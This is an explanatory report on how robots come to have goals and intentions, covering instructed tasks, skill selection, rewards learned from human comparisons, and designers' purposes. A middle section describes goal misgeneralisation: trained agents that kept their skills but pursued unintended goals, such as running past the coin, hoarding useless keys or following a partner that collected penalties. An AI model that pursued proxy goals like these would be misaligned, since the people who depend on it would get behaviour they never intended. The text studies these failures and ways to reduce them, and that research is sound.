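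Ahn and colleagues tested 101 requests in a replica of an office kitchen. The robot chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried out 74%. When they removed the chance of success from the score, the robot chose a suitable sequence for 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for 11 requests that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings. In the real kitchen, the full system planned almost as well as in the replica but carried out only 60% of the requests.

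SayCan had little of the persistence that Cohen and Levesque require. Most failures on long requests occurred because the language model selected "done" too early, for example after the robot had brought one object but not the second. The program also added each skill's name to the text without checking whether the skill had worked. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe an extension, Inner Monologue, that feeds reports of success, descriptions of the scene or human comments back to the language model.

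By 2026, some designers had dropped the fixed list. In Zhang and colleagues' household robot, a model writes each subgoal as free text. Vision-language-action models produce motor commands from the instruction and camera images, without scoring a list of skills. They can still behave as if they were choosing from a list, however. When Fang and colleagues gave one of these models, π0.5, a new task in a familiar scene, it usually performed the task it had been trained to do there.

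### Temporal options

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from numerical rewards, "option" has a technical meaning. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define it as a reusable stretch of behaviour with three parts:

o = ⟨I, π, β⟩

An option consists of I, the set of states in which the behaviour can start; π, the policy that selects actions while it runs; and β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. In one example, a robot docks with its battery charger. The behaviour can start whenever the charger is in sight, a handwritten policy steers the robot in, and the behaviour stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

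This report calls such a behaviour a temporal option, to distinguish it from a pre-defined option, which is anything that designers put on the robot's list. "Cup on table" can be a pre-defined option without a policy attached, and a robot can learn a temporal option that no designer listed. An option is both when designers supply a list of temporal options. *DynoPlan* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2019) gives a two-armed robot four such options for assembling gears: pick up a gear, move an arm quickly, move it cautiously around people, and push the gear onto a peg. The method simulates where each available option would lead, estimates how close that state is to the finished assembly, and runs the best one. The paper shows that the estimate closely followed the progress of a separate trial, but gives no success rate for the assembly.

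A robot can run a temporal option without having an intention, although running one is a little like carrying out an intention because the robot keeps to one course until a stopping condition is met. Sutton and colleagues count single actions as options, including muscle twitches and the turning force at a joint, so if running an option were enough for an intention, every twitch would be intended. A longer option doesn't have to involve an intention either. The robot can follow the docking policy to its charger without working out any means or excluding any other plan.

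Sutton and colleagues also show that a robot can earn more reward by abandoning an option before it finishes. Let Q(s, o) be the expected total reward if the robot continues option o from state s, and let V(s) be the expected total reward if it chooses again. They prove that stopping whenever Q(s, o) is less than V(s) never lowers the expected reward, and raises it if such states can occur. In a simulated navigation task, a program that went all the way to each landmark before choosing the next needed 600 steps. When it could switch early, it took a more direct route and needed 474. The best possible route took 425.

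Bratman thought that agents should often avoid reconsidering because it takes time and effort. Here, reconsidering takes little computation because the program has already calculated the values and only has to compare them. The result applies less well when the world changes in a way that makes those values wrong, because the program then has to calculate them again. That situation led Rao and Georgeff to store intentions.

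### Whether intention comes before planning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, uses reinforcement learning to challenge Bratman more directly. It attributes to him the claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it prompts a switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means.

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another and how rewarding the outcomes are. It can then simulate a series of actions before performing any of them. The proposal in the abstract is that planning is this simulation of outcomes. The evidence comes from experiments in which an agent's first choice affects which options are available for its second. Agents often change their first choice when experimenters alter how it affects the later options or how rewarding those options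 are, as expected if the agents were simulating both choices.

Suppose that delivering the cup is worth 10 points to the robot, wiping the table is worth 6, and the kitchen door is open half the time. Simulation gives "bring cup" an expected value of 5, so the robot wipes the table. If someone props the door open, the value rises to 10 and the robot fetches the cup. The available means help determine which end the robot chooses, so it doesn't settle on an end first and then look for a means. On this account, deliberating and planning are the same process, so an intention cannot come before planning and is at best simultaneous with it.

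Bratman can accept much of this. A traveller who knew that he could not reach the airport would not decide to fly, so means affect the choice of ends on Bratman's view too. But the traveller in his example decided to fly on Sunday before working out whether to take a cab or a bus. According to the abstract, simulation can also cover fine details, such as the angles of an arm reaching for a drink, if they are grouped into temporal options. Yet Sutton and colleagues' program used such options to plan room by room and left the individual steps to each option's policy. This partly restores Bratman's order, in which ends are chosen before means, although a defender of the abstract could say that following a stored policy isn't reasoning about means.

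A better reply concerns what happens after the decision. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026), an abstract for the same conference, discusses someone who has to do something unpleasant before Friday and can postpone it each day. Suppose that posting a parcel is worth 10 points and the unpleasant trip subtracts 3, but seems to subtract 4 on the day itself. Each day's delay also brings a 10% chance that posting will become impossible. On Sunday, Monday looks like the best day to go. On Monday, going now seems to be worth 10 − 4 = 6, while going tomorrow seems to be worth 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 6.3. An agent that decides afresh each day will therefore wait, and will wait again on Tuesday and Wednesday for the same reason. It will go on Thursday, the last possible day, unless posting has become impossible by then, which is 27% likely after three delays. An agent that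 formed an intention on Sunday and does not reconsider it will go on Monday.

The abstract considers three ways reinforcement learning might explain why people manage to act early. The action may not really have been costly for them, the growing risk may lead them to adopt a higher-level policy for controlling their choices, or they may simulate the early action and store it as part of a larger unit. The abstract concludes that none is satisfactory, because such models always treat a decision as one about the next step. The second explanation seems the most promising, but if the higher-level policy keeps the agent on course when the day's own calculation favours waiting, it does much of what Bratman says an intention does.

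The objection therefore works against the view that an agent strictly fixes its end before considering any means, but agents may still need intentions once they have chosen. This defence of intentions applies better to people than to many robots. A robot that gives today's drawbacks the same weight as tomorrow's has no temptation to resist, so its main reason to keep to a decision is to avoid the computation needed to make a new one.

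### Choosing from someone else's menu

Selecting a goal, rather than being given one, does not by itself make a robot's intention more its own. Suppose the designers replace the selecting robot's deliberation step with a random number generator, which picks "bring cup". Nobody told the robot to bring the cup, yet the pick reflects nothing about the robot. A random pick can still lead to an intention. Someone who can't decide between two restaurants may toss a coin, and she then intends to go to the one that wins. She has accepted the result, and she acts on it by booking a table and turning down other invitations. A robot could likewise commit itself to a random pick, but the randomness would do nothing to make the intention its own.

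A rigid priority rule takes account of the robot's condition. It might send the robot to recharge if the battery is below 20%, to fetch the cup if the battery is fine and there is a cup on the counter, and otherwise to wipe the table. Anyone who knew the rule and the sensor readings could predict the choice, which is no objection in itself, since friends can often predict what a person will order. The rule's flaw is that nothing else can count for or against an option. If the battery were at 19% and guests were sitting down to dinner, the robot would still go to its charger, because its designers had decided in advance that charging a low battery came first.

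A robot that scores its options could weigh the guests' needs against its battery level and estimate whether it had enough charge for one more trip. This is closer to acting for a reason in Anscombe's sense, because a fact can favour one option and still be outweighed. SayCan's scores worked somewhat like this, but they came from a language model trained on human text and from estimates learned from people's ratings of the robot's attempts. The robot could not question the weight given to each consideration.

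Being confined to a list of pre-defined goals doesn't prevent a robot from having an intention of its own. A person can form her own intention by choosing from options that someone else set. A diner who picks soup from three dishes intends to eat soup, even though the cook limited her choice. Unlike the robot, she could also leave or ask for another dish. A hospital patient who has to tick one of three boxes can't do either, yet her choice of soup is still her own.

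A patient choosing from a menu has her own reasons for choosing, which don't come from whoever wrote the menu. She likes soup, she had pasta yesterday, and she can wish for an omelette that isn't listed. In OASIS, the designers gave each aircraft program only the most fuel-efficient trajectories as options, so it could not compare them with flying low at full speed, which its plans did not include. When a robot selects its goals from a list, its designers have written the list and decided how the robot ranks the goals. If its household's preferences shaped the ranking instead, the robot would be a little more like the patient, because the basis for its choice would no longer come from the people who wrote the options, though it would still come from other people.

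## Goals shaped by a learned reward function

The trained cup robot got its goal from a score, not from an instruction or a list. The word "learned" is ambiguous here because a program can learn three different things.

| What people supply | What the program learns |
|---|---|
| A reward function written by hand | A policy |
| Demonstrations or comparisons | A reward function, and then a policy |
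| Rewards from any source | An explicit goal, and then a policy |

If an engineer writes the reward function by hand, such as "one point when the red cup is on the table", the software only has to learn the policy. The cup robot's engineers estimated the reward function from people's answers, so their software had to learn both what counts as success and how to achieve it. A robot that extracts goals converts its rewards into targets it can store, such as a position for its hand.

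### Estimating a reward from people

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour, usually a person's demonstrations, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This requires an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a popular one:

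p(τ | R) ∝ exp(R(τ))

Here τ is a trajectory, a whole course of movement, and R(τ) is its total reward. Under the formula, better trajectories are more likely, but the demonstrator may occasionally choose a poor one. Suppose one route from the counter to the table crosses a rug and another goes around it, and the demonstrator goes around the rug nine times out of ten. That route is nine times as likely as the other, so its reward must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. With many routes, the program gives a weight to each relevant feature, such as distance or contact with the rug, and adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated routes as likely as possible.

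Demonstrations never determine the reward completely. Doubling every reward leaves the same route best, so a perfect demonstrator's behaviour doesn't reveal the scale. That ambiguity is harmless, but another kind can change what the robot does. If a dog was asleep on the rug during every demonstration, a reward for avoiding the rug and a reward for avoiding the dog explain the demonstrations equally well. Once the dog moves, the robot's behaviour will depend on which reward the program chose.

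People can also compare recordings, which is easier than demonstrating a task that they can't do themselves. The usual way to turn their answers into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Suppose the reward is 2.1 for a recording in which the cup ends up on the table and 1.0 for one in which the robot leaves it on the counter. Then exp 2.1 is about 8.17 and exp 1.0 is about 2.72, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first recording 8.17 / (8.17 + 2.72), or about 75%, of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, here 1.1, so rewards of 102.1 and 101.0 would give the same 75%. A difference of 2.2 would give 90%.

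In training, the program takes people's answers and adjusts R so that the formula makes those answers as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. A better check is whether the reward function predicts comparisons not used in training. The same model can combine comparisons with demonstrations. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) pairs experts' trajectories with bad ones and adjusts the reward so that the experts' trajectories score higher.

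Engineers often have to infer a reward function from only a few human answers. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), which covered tabletop and navigation tasks, each participant compared six pairs of robot trajectories per task. Physical robots then acted on the reward functions inferred from these comparisons. Six either-or answers can distinguish at most 64 reward functions, so a program that learns this way has to choose its questions carefully.

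*Robometer* (2026) describes a reward model intended for many robots and tasks. Given an instruction and one or two videos of a robot, a vision-language model learns to estimate the robot's progress, recognise success, and pick the video that better satisfies the instruction. The researchers compared two ways of learning from preferences. The Bradley-Terry version scored each video separately, while the other looked at both together and predicted the preference directly. On test data unlike the training data, the second method raised a measure of reward alignment from 0.862 to 0.948. It also raised agreement with the correct ranking of trajectories from 0.325 to 0.655, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures measure how well the model scores videos, and a robot trained on the scores could still behave badly.

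The people who give the answers can also disagree with the engineers. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short stretches of robot behaviour. They could see the score from the engineers' reward function, displayed as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring movement, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that a choice between two recordings is ambiguous as well as noisy. Someone who prefers the first recording of the cup robot may like the robot's speed or how gently it puts the cup down, and their answer doesn't show which.

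### Why the reward is not automatically the goal

Suppose the engineers have perfectly estimated the reward as 1 if the red cup reaches the table and 0 otherwise. The trained robot may still have a different goal. After training, the only trace of the reward may be its effect on the policy in the situations that came up during training.

If the red cup had always stood at the left end of the counter during training, with a blue cup at the right end, at least two policies would have earned full reward.

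| Policy | Reward in training | Reward after the cups swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the red cup | 1 | 1 |
| Bring the cup on the left | 1 | 0 |

These policies earn the same rewards in training, so which one the robot learns depends on things like the design of its network and the random numbers training started from. If it learned to bring the cup on the left and someone swaps the cups, it will steer around the chairs, grip the blue cup securely and set it down on the table without a spill.

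Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The robot keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. If it had frozen in front of the counter or dropped the cup, its abilities would have failed. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, but its behaviour must fit a different goal instead. A system counts as able to do a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything. On this account, the robot has the goal of bringing the left-hand cup because that goal describes what it does.

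A robot may learn the wrong goal even if a few training situations distinguish it from the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for training that maximises average reward. Let α be the share of training situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, and let ε be how far below the best possible average reward a policy can fall and still be acceptable. If α is no larger than ε, some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a robot is trained to bring the red cup, which stands on the right in 1% of training runs and on the left in the rest. A robot that always brought the left-hand cup would earn 99% of the possible reward, so training that accepts 99% could stop there. In a home where the red cup is on the right nine days out of ten, the same robot would earn 10%. The theorem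 shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* suggests how this might happen in a robot that plans ahead. Such a robot can't query the reward function about futures it has only imagined, so it has to learn to predict rewards. Whenever a reward differs from the prediction, a simple learning rule changes the value of whatever the robot was representing at the time. When the cup robot receives its reward, it has just handled an object that was both red and on the left, so the rule may assign value to either feature. If "left" gains the value and comes to predict the reward accurately, no error remains to correct, and "red" may never gain any value. The post concludes that a planner of this kind is generally trying to do something other than maximise its reward signal. Whether a robot without such a planner tries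 to do anything is a harder question, which tests of intention have to address.

### What trained agents went after

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to show goal misgeneralisation, using simple video games. In one of them, CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that an agent trained this way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

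In a maze game, a mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another mouse learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had apparently learned to pursue colour rather than shape. Its reward function had been correct throughout, but the training mazes had never required the mouse to choose between the two.

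In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, but each chest needed a key, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It treated collecting keys as if it were an end rather than a means of opening chests. In Bratman's terms, someone who intends to open the chests has a reason to fetch a key only if there is a chest left to open with it, so the agent's behaviour is poor evidence that it intended to open chests.

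Engineers cannot always identify an agent's goal by looking inside it. The CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for reaching the coin, had two parts: an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

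Shah and colleagues found that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even when its inputs included the reward it had just received. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could learn the order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected one penalty after another. Following the partner had become its goal, at least in Shah and colleagues' behavioural sense.

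An agent that runs to the right may be pursuing a goal or only following a habit. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test that compares two explanations of an agent's path: either the agent was pursuing some reward function, or it was a device that maps positions to moves without any aim. They applied the test to paths of known types in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the target's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and only 0.07 for a path that got stuck. Because the test can give a negative result, a positive one is more informative. But someone has to supply a list of possible goals, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

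Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such goals more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents had a single target, such as a red cross, and others had a second target in a later stage of training. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. They scored each object for each agent with the formula that the Bradley-Terry model applies to people's choices. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-back pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent in situations that training had never covered, although their rewards did not require consistency.

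Agents that had moved on to a second target still valued features of the first. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second target's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The forum post's account predicts this, because a new feature adds little information when another feature already predicts the reward. A robot's goal can thus depend on its whole training history, so the most recent reward function may be a poor guide to that goal.

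Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what the mouse did with the yellow gem. The two results are compatible because the strength of the effect varied by feature. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, so a thin line may be a shape with a weak effect. Brown and Young also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of task, so their ranking of features may not apply to a robot with a camera in a kitchen.

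More varied training often helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the maze, however, the mouse kept relying on location until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training situations by regret, the gap between what the policy earns and what the best policy would earn. If the cup robot always went left, this method would keep putting the red cup on the right. They prove that a policy which keeps its worst-case regret close to the minimum can't misgeneralise within the range of situations available for training. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The method also needs a correct reward in unusual situations, where a reward estimated from people's comparisons may be least reliable.

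These agents acted in games and grids, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a related error in a physical robot that pulled books from a shelf. The robot was supposed to pull in a different direction when another book lay on top of its target. In its training data, each direction had mostly appeared with one background colour. Against a white background, it often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. Rebalancing the training data raised this to 84%. The robot had learned from demonstrations, not rewards, and its error was in how it removed the book, not which book it removed. But as in the cup example, the error arose because two features had occurred together in training and the robot followed the wrong one.

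### Extracting a goal from rewards

In all these cases an observer works out the goal from behaviour. Rolf and Asada wanted robots to work out goals for themselves, in a form that they could use. Their method, latent goal analysis, extends the formula that scored an action by how close its outcome came to a given goal:

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e₁(c) + e₂(a)

The context c is what the robot senses before it acts, and the function h maps it to a goal. As before, a is the action and f gives its outcome. The distance between goal and outcome doesn't determine the whole reward, so e₁ adds the part that depends only on the context, and e₂ adds the part that depends only on the action. The robot receives only the rewards and has to learn all four functions.

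Rolf and Asada prove that such functions exist for any reward function, or at least can approximate any continuous one as closely as desired. They first write the reward as a sum of products of features, some describing the context and some the action. The coefficients of the products that combine a context feature with an action feature form a matrix. They factor this matrix into two, which is always possible, to get h and f, and then choose e₁ and e₂ to correct the remainder. There are infinitely many ways to do this. They keep the few dimensions that matter most to the reward, and then choose the version that leaves as little as possible to e₁ and e₂.

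The first test of the method was choosing a featured article for Yahoo's front page, using records of about 1.6 million visits. The context consisted of 116 anonymous facts about the visitor, the action was to show one of 49 articles, and the reward was a click. The goal is a point in a space of interests, and the program tries to show an article close to it. With five or more dimensions, the method earned an estimated 2.25 times as many clicks as random choice, while a standard method needed eight dimensions to reach 2.15 times. This shows that the extracted goals are compact, but most of the improvement over random choice came from showing articles that were popular with everyone. The program earned 2.06 times as many clicks as random choice by doing only that, with no dimensions and therefore no goals.

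The other experiment used a simulated arm with three joints and an object that moved in front of it. The arm's reward was the amount of eye-catching detail in its field of view, which was greatest when its hand and the object were close together. It received no reward for touching the object. In five runs of a million steps each, the program learned an outcome function that tracked the position of the hand and a goal function that tracked the object. The errors were about 0.2 for the hand and 0.05 for the object, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no information. When the program used the extracted goals to choose movements, the hand touched the object every time.

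The designers made the task easier by giving the program the coordinates of the hand and the object, mixed with irrelevant numbers, so it did not have to find them in an image. They also decided that the goal should have two dimensions, but they did not specify that the object was the thing to reach.

### A goal in the robot or in the description

Since any reward function can take this form, the fact that a particular one does tells us nothing about the robot. Suppose that a robot wipes a table and earns a reward of 2ca, where c is how dirty the table is and a is how hard the robot wipes, both between 0 and 1. Simple algebra gives

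2ca = −(c − a)² + c² + a²

This has the form of Rolf and Asada's equation, with c as the goal and a as the outcome. On this reading, the robot's goal is to wipe exactly as hard as the table is dirty, but if the table is at all dirty, the robot earns the most by wiping as hard as it can, because the a² term outweighs the penalty for missing that goal. The same reward can also be written as −(2c − a/2)² + 4c² + a²/4, which would make the goal to wipe four times as hard as the table is dirty. Rolf and Asada's preference for small leftover terms selects the first version, but that is a rule for choosing between descriptions, and nothing in the robot has to correspond to it.

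The proof therefore shows that one can always ascribe a goal to a system with rewards, not that the system has one. The reaching experiment provides better evidence because the program used the goal. It calculated h(c), passed the result to the part that chose the movement, and moved the arm accordingly. If an engineer had changed that value, the hand would have gone somewhere else. Such a goal is as real as the entry on the selecting robot's list, and an engineer can find it in the same way. The policy that brings the left-hand cup may contain nothing comparable, even though "bring the left-hand cup" describes its behaviour perfectly.

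Rolf and Asada ask whether the arm's goals are its "own" but leave the question open. The program formed the goals using a reward that the designers chose, and philosophers disagree about whether that choice undermines the robot's ownership of the goals.

Findings in psychology raise a different difficulty for the idea that goals are summaries of rewards. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews evidence that people's goals also determine what they find rewarding. Runners judge a marathon time by the target they set beforehand, and people can immediately treat a neutral, unfamiliar outcome as rewarding if it fits their current goal. If a guest asks for the red cup, finding it becomes satisfying to the host, although red cups meant nothing to her a minute earlier. Rolf and Asada's method has no step in which a new goal changes the reward. This doesn't refute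 their account, since a more basic reward, such as pleasing guests, might explain why the host adopted the goal. But a complete theory would need to cover both how rewards give rise to goals and how goals change what is rewarding.

### Whether every goal can be a reward

Latent goal analysis turns rewards into goals. The reward hypothesis concerns the reverse, holding that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. If this is false, even a perfectly estimated reward function cannot express some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises researchers for taking the hypothesis for granted, but credits it with inspiring many of the field's successes.

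Bowling and colleagues treated a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes. They proved that a reward function scoring each step separately can capture these preferences only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from standard expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns timing.

The independence axiom rules out some common attitudes to risk. Suppose a hospital robot can either deliver one dose of medicine for certain or take a route with a 10/11 chance of delivering five doses and a 1/11 chance of delivering none. Many people would want the certain dose. Now suppose the ward door is locked 89% of the time, so that nothing arrives by either route. The choice is then between an 11% chance of one dose and a 10% chance of five, and many of the same people would switch to the route that might deliver five. No reward function can reproduce this switch. If delivering nothing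 is worth 0, preferring the certain dose means R(1) > (10/11) × R(5). Multiplying both sides by 0.11 gives 0.11 × R(1) > 0.10 × R(5), so the robot must prefer the single dose in the second case too. This example is a simplified version of the Allais paradox, which Abel and colleagues cite.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the switch is a mistake that nobody should build into a robot, but this reply works less well for a security robot that should vary its rounds so that burglars can't predict them. The decision problems that reinforcement learning usually assumes always have a best policy that involves no randomness, so a reward for each place visited never makes it necessary to be unpredictable. Engineers could add a reward for randomness itself, but that would score the policy as a whole rather than its separate steps. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and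 Langdon, 2025) defines goals as preferences between whole probability distributions of experience. This definition suits the security robot better because a goal can then favour a mixture of routes over any single route.

Abel and colleagues also question completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Some philosophers think that certain values, such as happiness and justice, can't be compared in this way. A person who must choose between two incomparable things can pick one without judging it to be better. This counts against a defence that could be made of the axiom, that a robot has to do something, so its choice settles which outcome it ranks higher.

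Abel and colleagues do not reject the hypothesis, but they recommend that engineers check what the axioms exclude before writing a reward function. Engineers who estimate the reward from comparisons should check too, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns a number to every recording whether or not the people who answered could rank them. Suppose someone can't rank a quiet cup robot against a quick one and picks between them at random. Her answers will split evenly, and the model will give the two recordings equal rewards. Someone who valued the two equally should prefer the quick robot once it is made slightly quicker. But if she finds quietness and speed incomparable, she may still have no preference, and a robot trained on the estimated reward will favour speed anyway.

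## How goals from different sources combine in one robot

### One cup and six layers

The instructed, selecting and trained robots are simplifications, since one robot can be all three. Suppose a household robot takes spoken instructions, chooses among skills its designers listed, and has learned how to behave in a home from people's comparisons. A householder says "bring the red cup to the table", and the robot brings it.

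| Layer | What the robot is to do | Who or what fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's purpose | Be useful and hurt nobody | The company's managers and designers |
| Trained dispositions | Carry cups upright, keep off wet floors | Training on people's comparisons |
| Task | Get the red cup onto the table | The householder's instruction |
| Skill | "Go to kitchen", then "pick up cup" | A scoring rule, choosing from the designers' list |
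| Subgoal | Get the gripper around the cup without touching its neighbour | A planning program, using the camera image |
| Grip | Close the fingers to a certain width and force | A policy trained on demonstrations |

The householder set only the third row. The designers named the skills without knowing about her cup. Nobody chose how wide the fingers open, which depends on the cups the demonstrators happened to use.

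Only the last four rows form a chain in which each goal serves the one above it. Keeping off wet floors affects how the robot carries out any instruction, rather than serving this one, and it applies equally when the robot is on its way to the charger. The maker's purpose explains why the designers listed those skills and asked people those questions, but it may not be anywhere in the robot's memory.

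### Purposes, desires and goals

*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for relating these layers. An open-ended learning robot explores and acquires skills without an assigned task, so it may spend time on useless activities or do something unwanted, such as searching through somebody's bag. The framework is meant to focus this exploration on what people want.

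A purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, such as having fruit sorted into containers. A desire is the robot's internal representation of a purpose, and the term implies no feeling. Designers build in some desires, such as keeping the battery charged, which Baldassarre and colleagues call needs. The robot learns other desires, called missions, from its users. A goal is specific to one setting, unlike a desire. The mission of sorting fruit becomes "bananas in the basket, pineapples in the case" in one kitchen and "apples in the pot, pears on the plate" in another.

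The framework represents a purpose as a set of points with values attached. For "some apples in a basket on the table", one dimension could be the number of apples in the basket and the other the basket's distance from the table. The value u(p) of a point p rises with the first and falls with the second. The robot has its own space of descriptions, and a function f matches each of its points m to a point in the user's space. A mission then takes over the user's values:

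value of m to the robot = u(f(m))

If the robot's "three round objects in container 2" matches the user's "three apples in the basket", the two have the same value. The equation describes a robot that already understands its user. A real robot has to learn both u and f, and the alignment problem is how to ensure that it learns them correctly. Designers can avoid this learning by building the purpose into the robot as a need. Users can show the robot examples or state the purpose in words, although the user and the robot may still connect the same words to different things. The problem is easier when a householder just wants the cup on the table, because the robot only has to be able to reach one suitable spot. If the householder will later name any spot, the robot must be able to reach them all.

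The grounding problem is how to turn a desire into goals for a particular setting. A robot with the fruit mission might recognise two apples, two pears and two containers, and then imagine an arrangement that would satisfy it. Arbitration is choosing between desires. A strict hierarchy satisfies the most important desire up to a threshold before considering the next, which suits a desire not to hurt people. A softer method picks desires at random, favouring those with higher priority. With priorities of 2 and 1, a common version of this rule would pick the first desire 73% of the time, which is reasonable for desires about cups and batteries but not for safety.

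### Learning when to visit someone

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imagined robot that has two needs and, at first, an empty mission. The social need gives it 1 point for being where it sees a smiling person. The energy need gives it points for reaching a charger, with more points the emptier its battery is. It gets 0.7 points if the battery is at 0.3 and none if the battery is full.

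In eight trials, the robot explores two settings that each contain a person and a charger. People smile when it visits during the day, but at night they are asleep, so a visit brings no reward. The robot then replays its experiences and groups them by context. It finds that visits are rewarded during the day and that charging is rewarded when the battery is low.

The user now gives the robot the purpose of visiting people during the day. A daytime visit earns 1 point for the social need and 1 for the mission. Night visits still neither earn nor lose points, so the user adds a penalty of 10 for them and a small reward for recharging at night. If the robot both visits someone and recharges in one night, its mission score is −10 + 1 = −9.

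The robot's goal of visiting during the day comes from both its user and its designers, and either source would be enough. If the user withdrew her purpose, the robot would still gain by visiting, because its designers gave it a need for smiles. The example also shows how easily alignment can fail. If the robot wakes someone from a nap at three in the afternoon, it gets no smile but still earns the mission's point, because the user's rule was about daytime, though she probably cared about sleep. The scenario is not evidence that a real robot would learn any of this from eight trials, because Baldassarre and colleagues chose the robot's movements themselves, and the last four trials repeat the previous four to show how the scores change.

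Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, built part of the framework using language models. One model asks the user questions until she confirms that it has understood her. Another turns her purpose into missions with weights. A third writes a "drive" for each mission, a formula that equals zero when the robot has fulfilled the mission and grows as the situation gets further from it. For "red apple on the right side of the table", the drive was

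max(0, 0.5 − x)

where x is the apple's position across the table. At x = 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and beyond the middle it is zero. The same list included "red apple in hand" and "green apple in hand", which a single gripper can't satisfy together. Even one user's purpose can therefore require arbitration, which the system handled by giving later steps larger weights.

The researchers wrote 15 vague requests for each of three tasks. The dialogue took 4.5 rounds on average with text alone, and three when the user also supplied a picture of the intended result. For stacking cylinders by size, an expert judged the drives invalid in six of 15 cases, usually because the dialogue had left something ambiguous. The complete system then had to put a red cylinder in a box, pressing a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently succeeded in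 three or four steps, close to the minimum. The stacking failures suggest that the robot would do less well on tasks longer than this one.

The system also complicates the "task" row of the table. When a user says "place the apples where they belong", a language model trained on other people's text proposes a location. The user can correct the proposal, but if she accepts it, part of the instructed goal comes from the model's training.

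### When the robot sets the goal

Engineers can let the robot fill in the task row itself by using intrinsic motivation, a reward that depends on the robot's own experience and learning instead of on an assigned result. The reward can be for novelty (observing something new), surprise (making a wrong prediction) or competence (getting better at reaching a goal). Such a robot might push the cup, discover that it rolls, and adopt "cup at the edge of the table" as a goal to practise, although nobody asked for this goal or put it on a list.

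Designers still write the measure of what is interesting. For a very small robot that chooses which skills to practise, *tinyDSM* (2026) uses

motivation = novelty × progress × difficulty

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rolling the cup scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 on the three factors, while stacking it scores 0.5 on each. Multiplying the factors gives 0.081 for rolling and 0.125 for stacking, so the robot practises stacking. If the designers had added the factors instead, rolling would have scored 1.9 and stacking 1.5, and the robot would have practised rolling. The robot sets its own goal in both cases, but which goal it sets depends on whether the designers chose to multiply or add.

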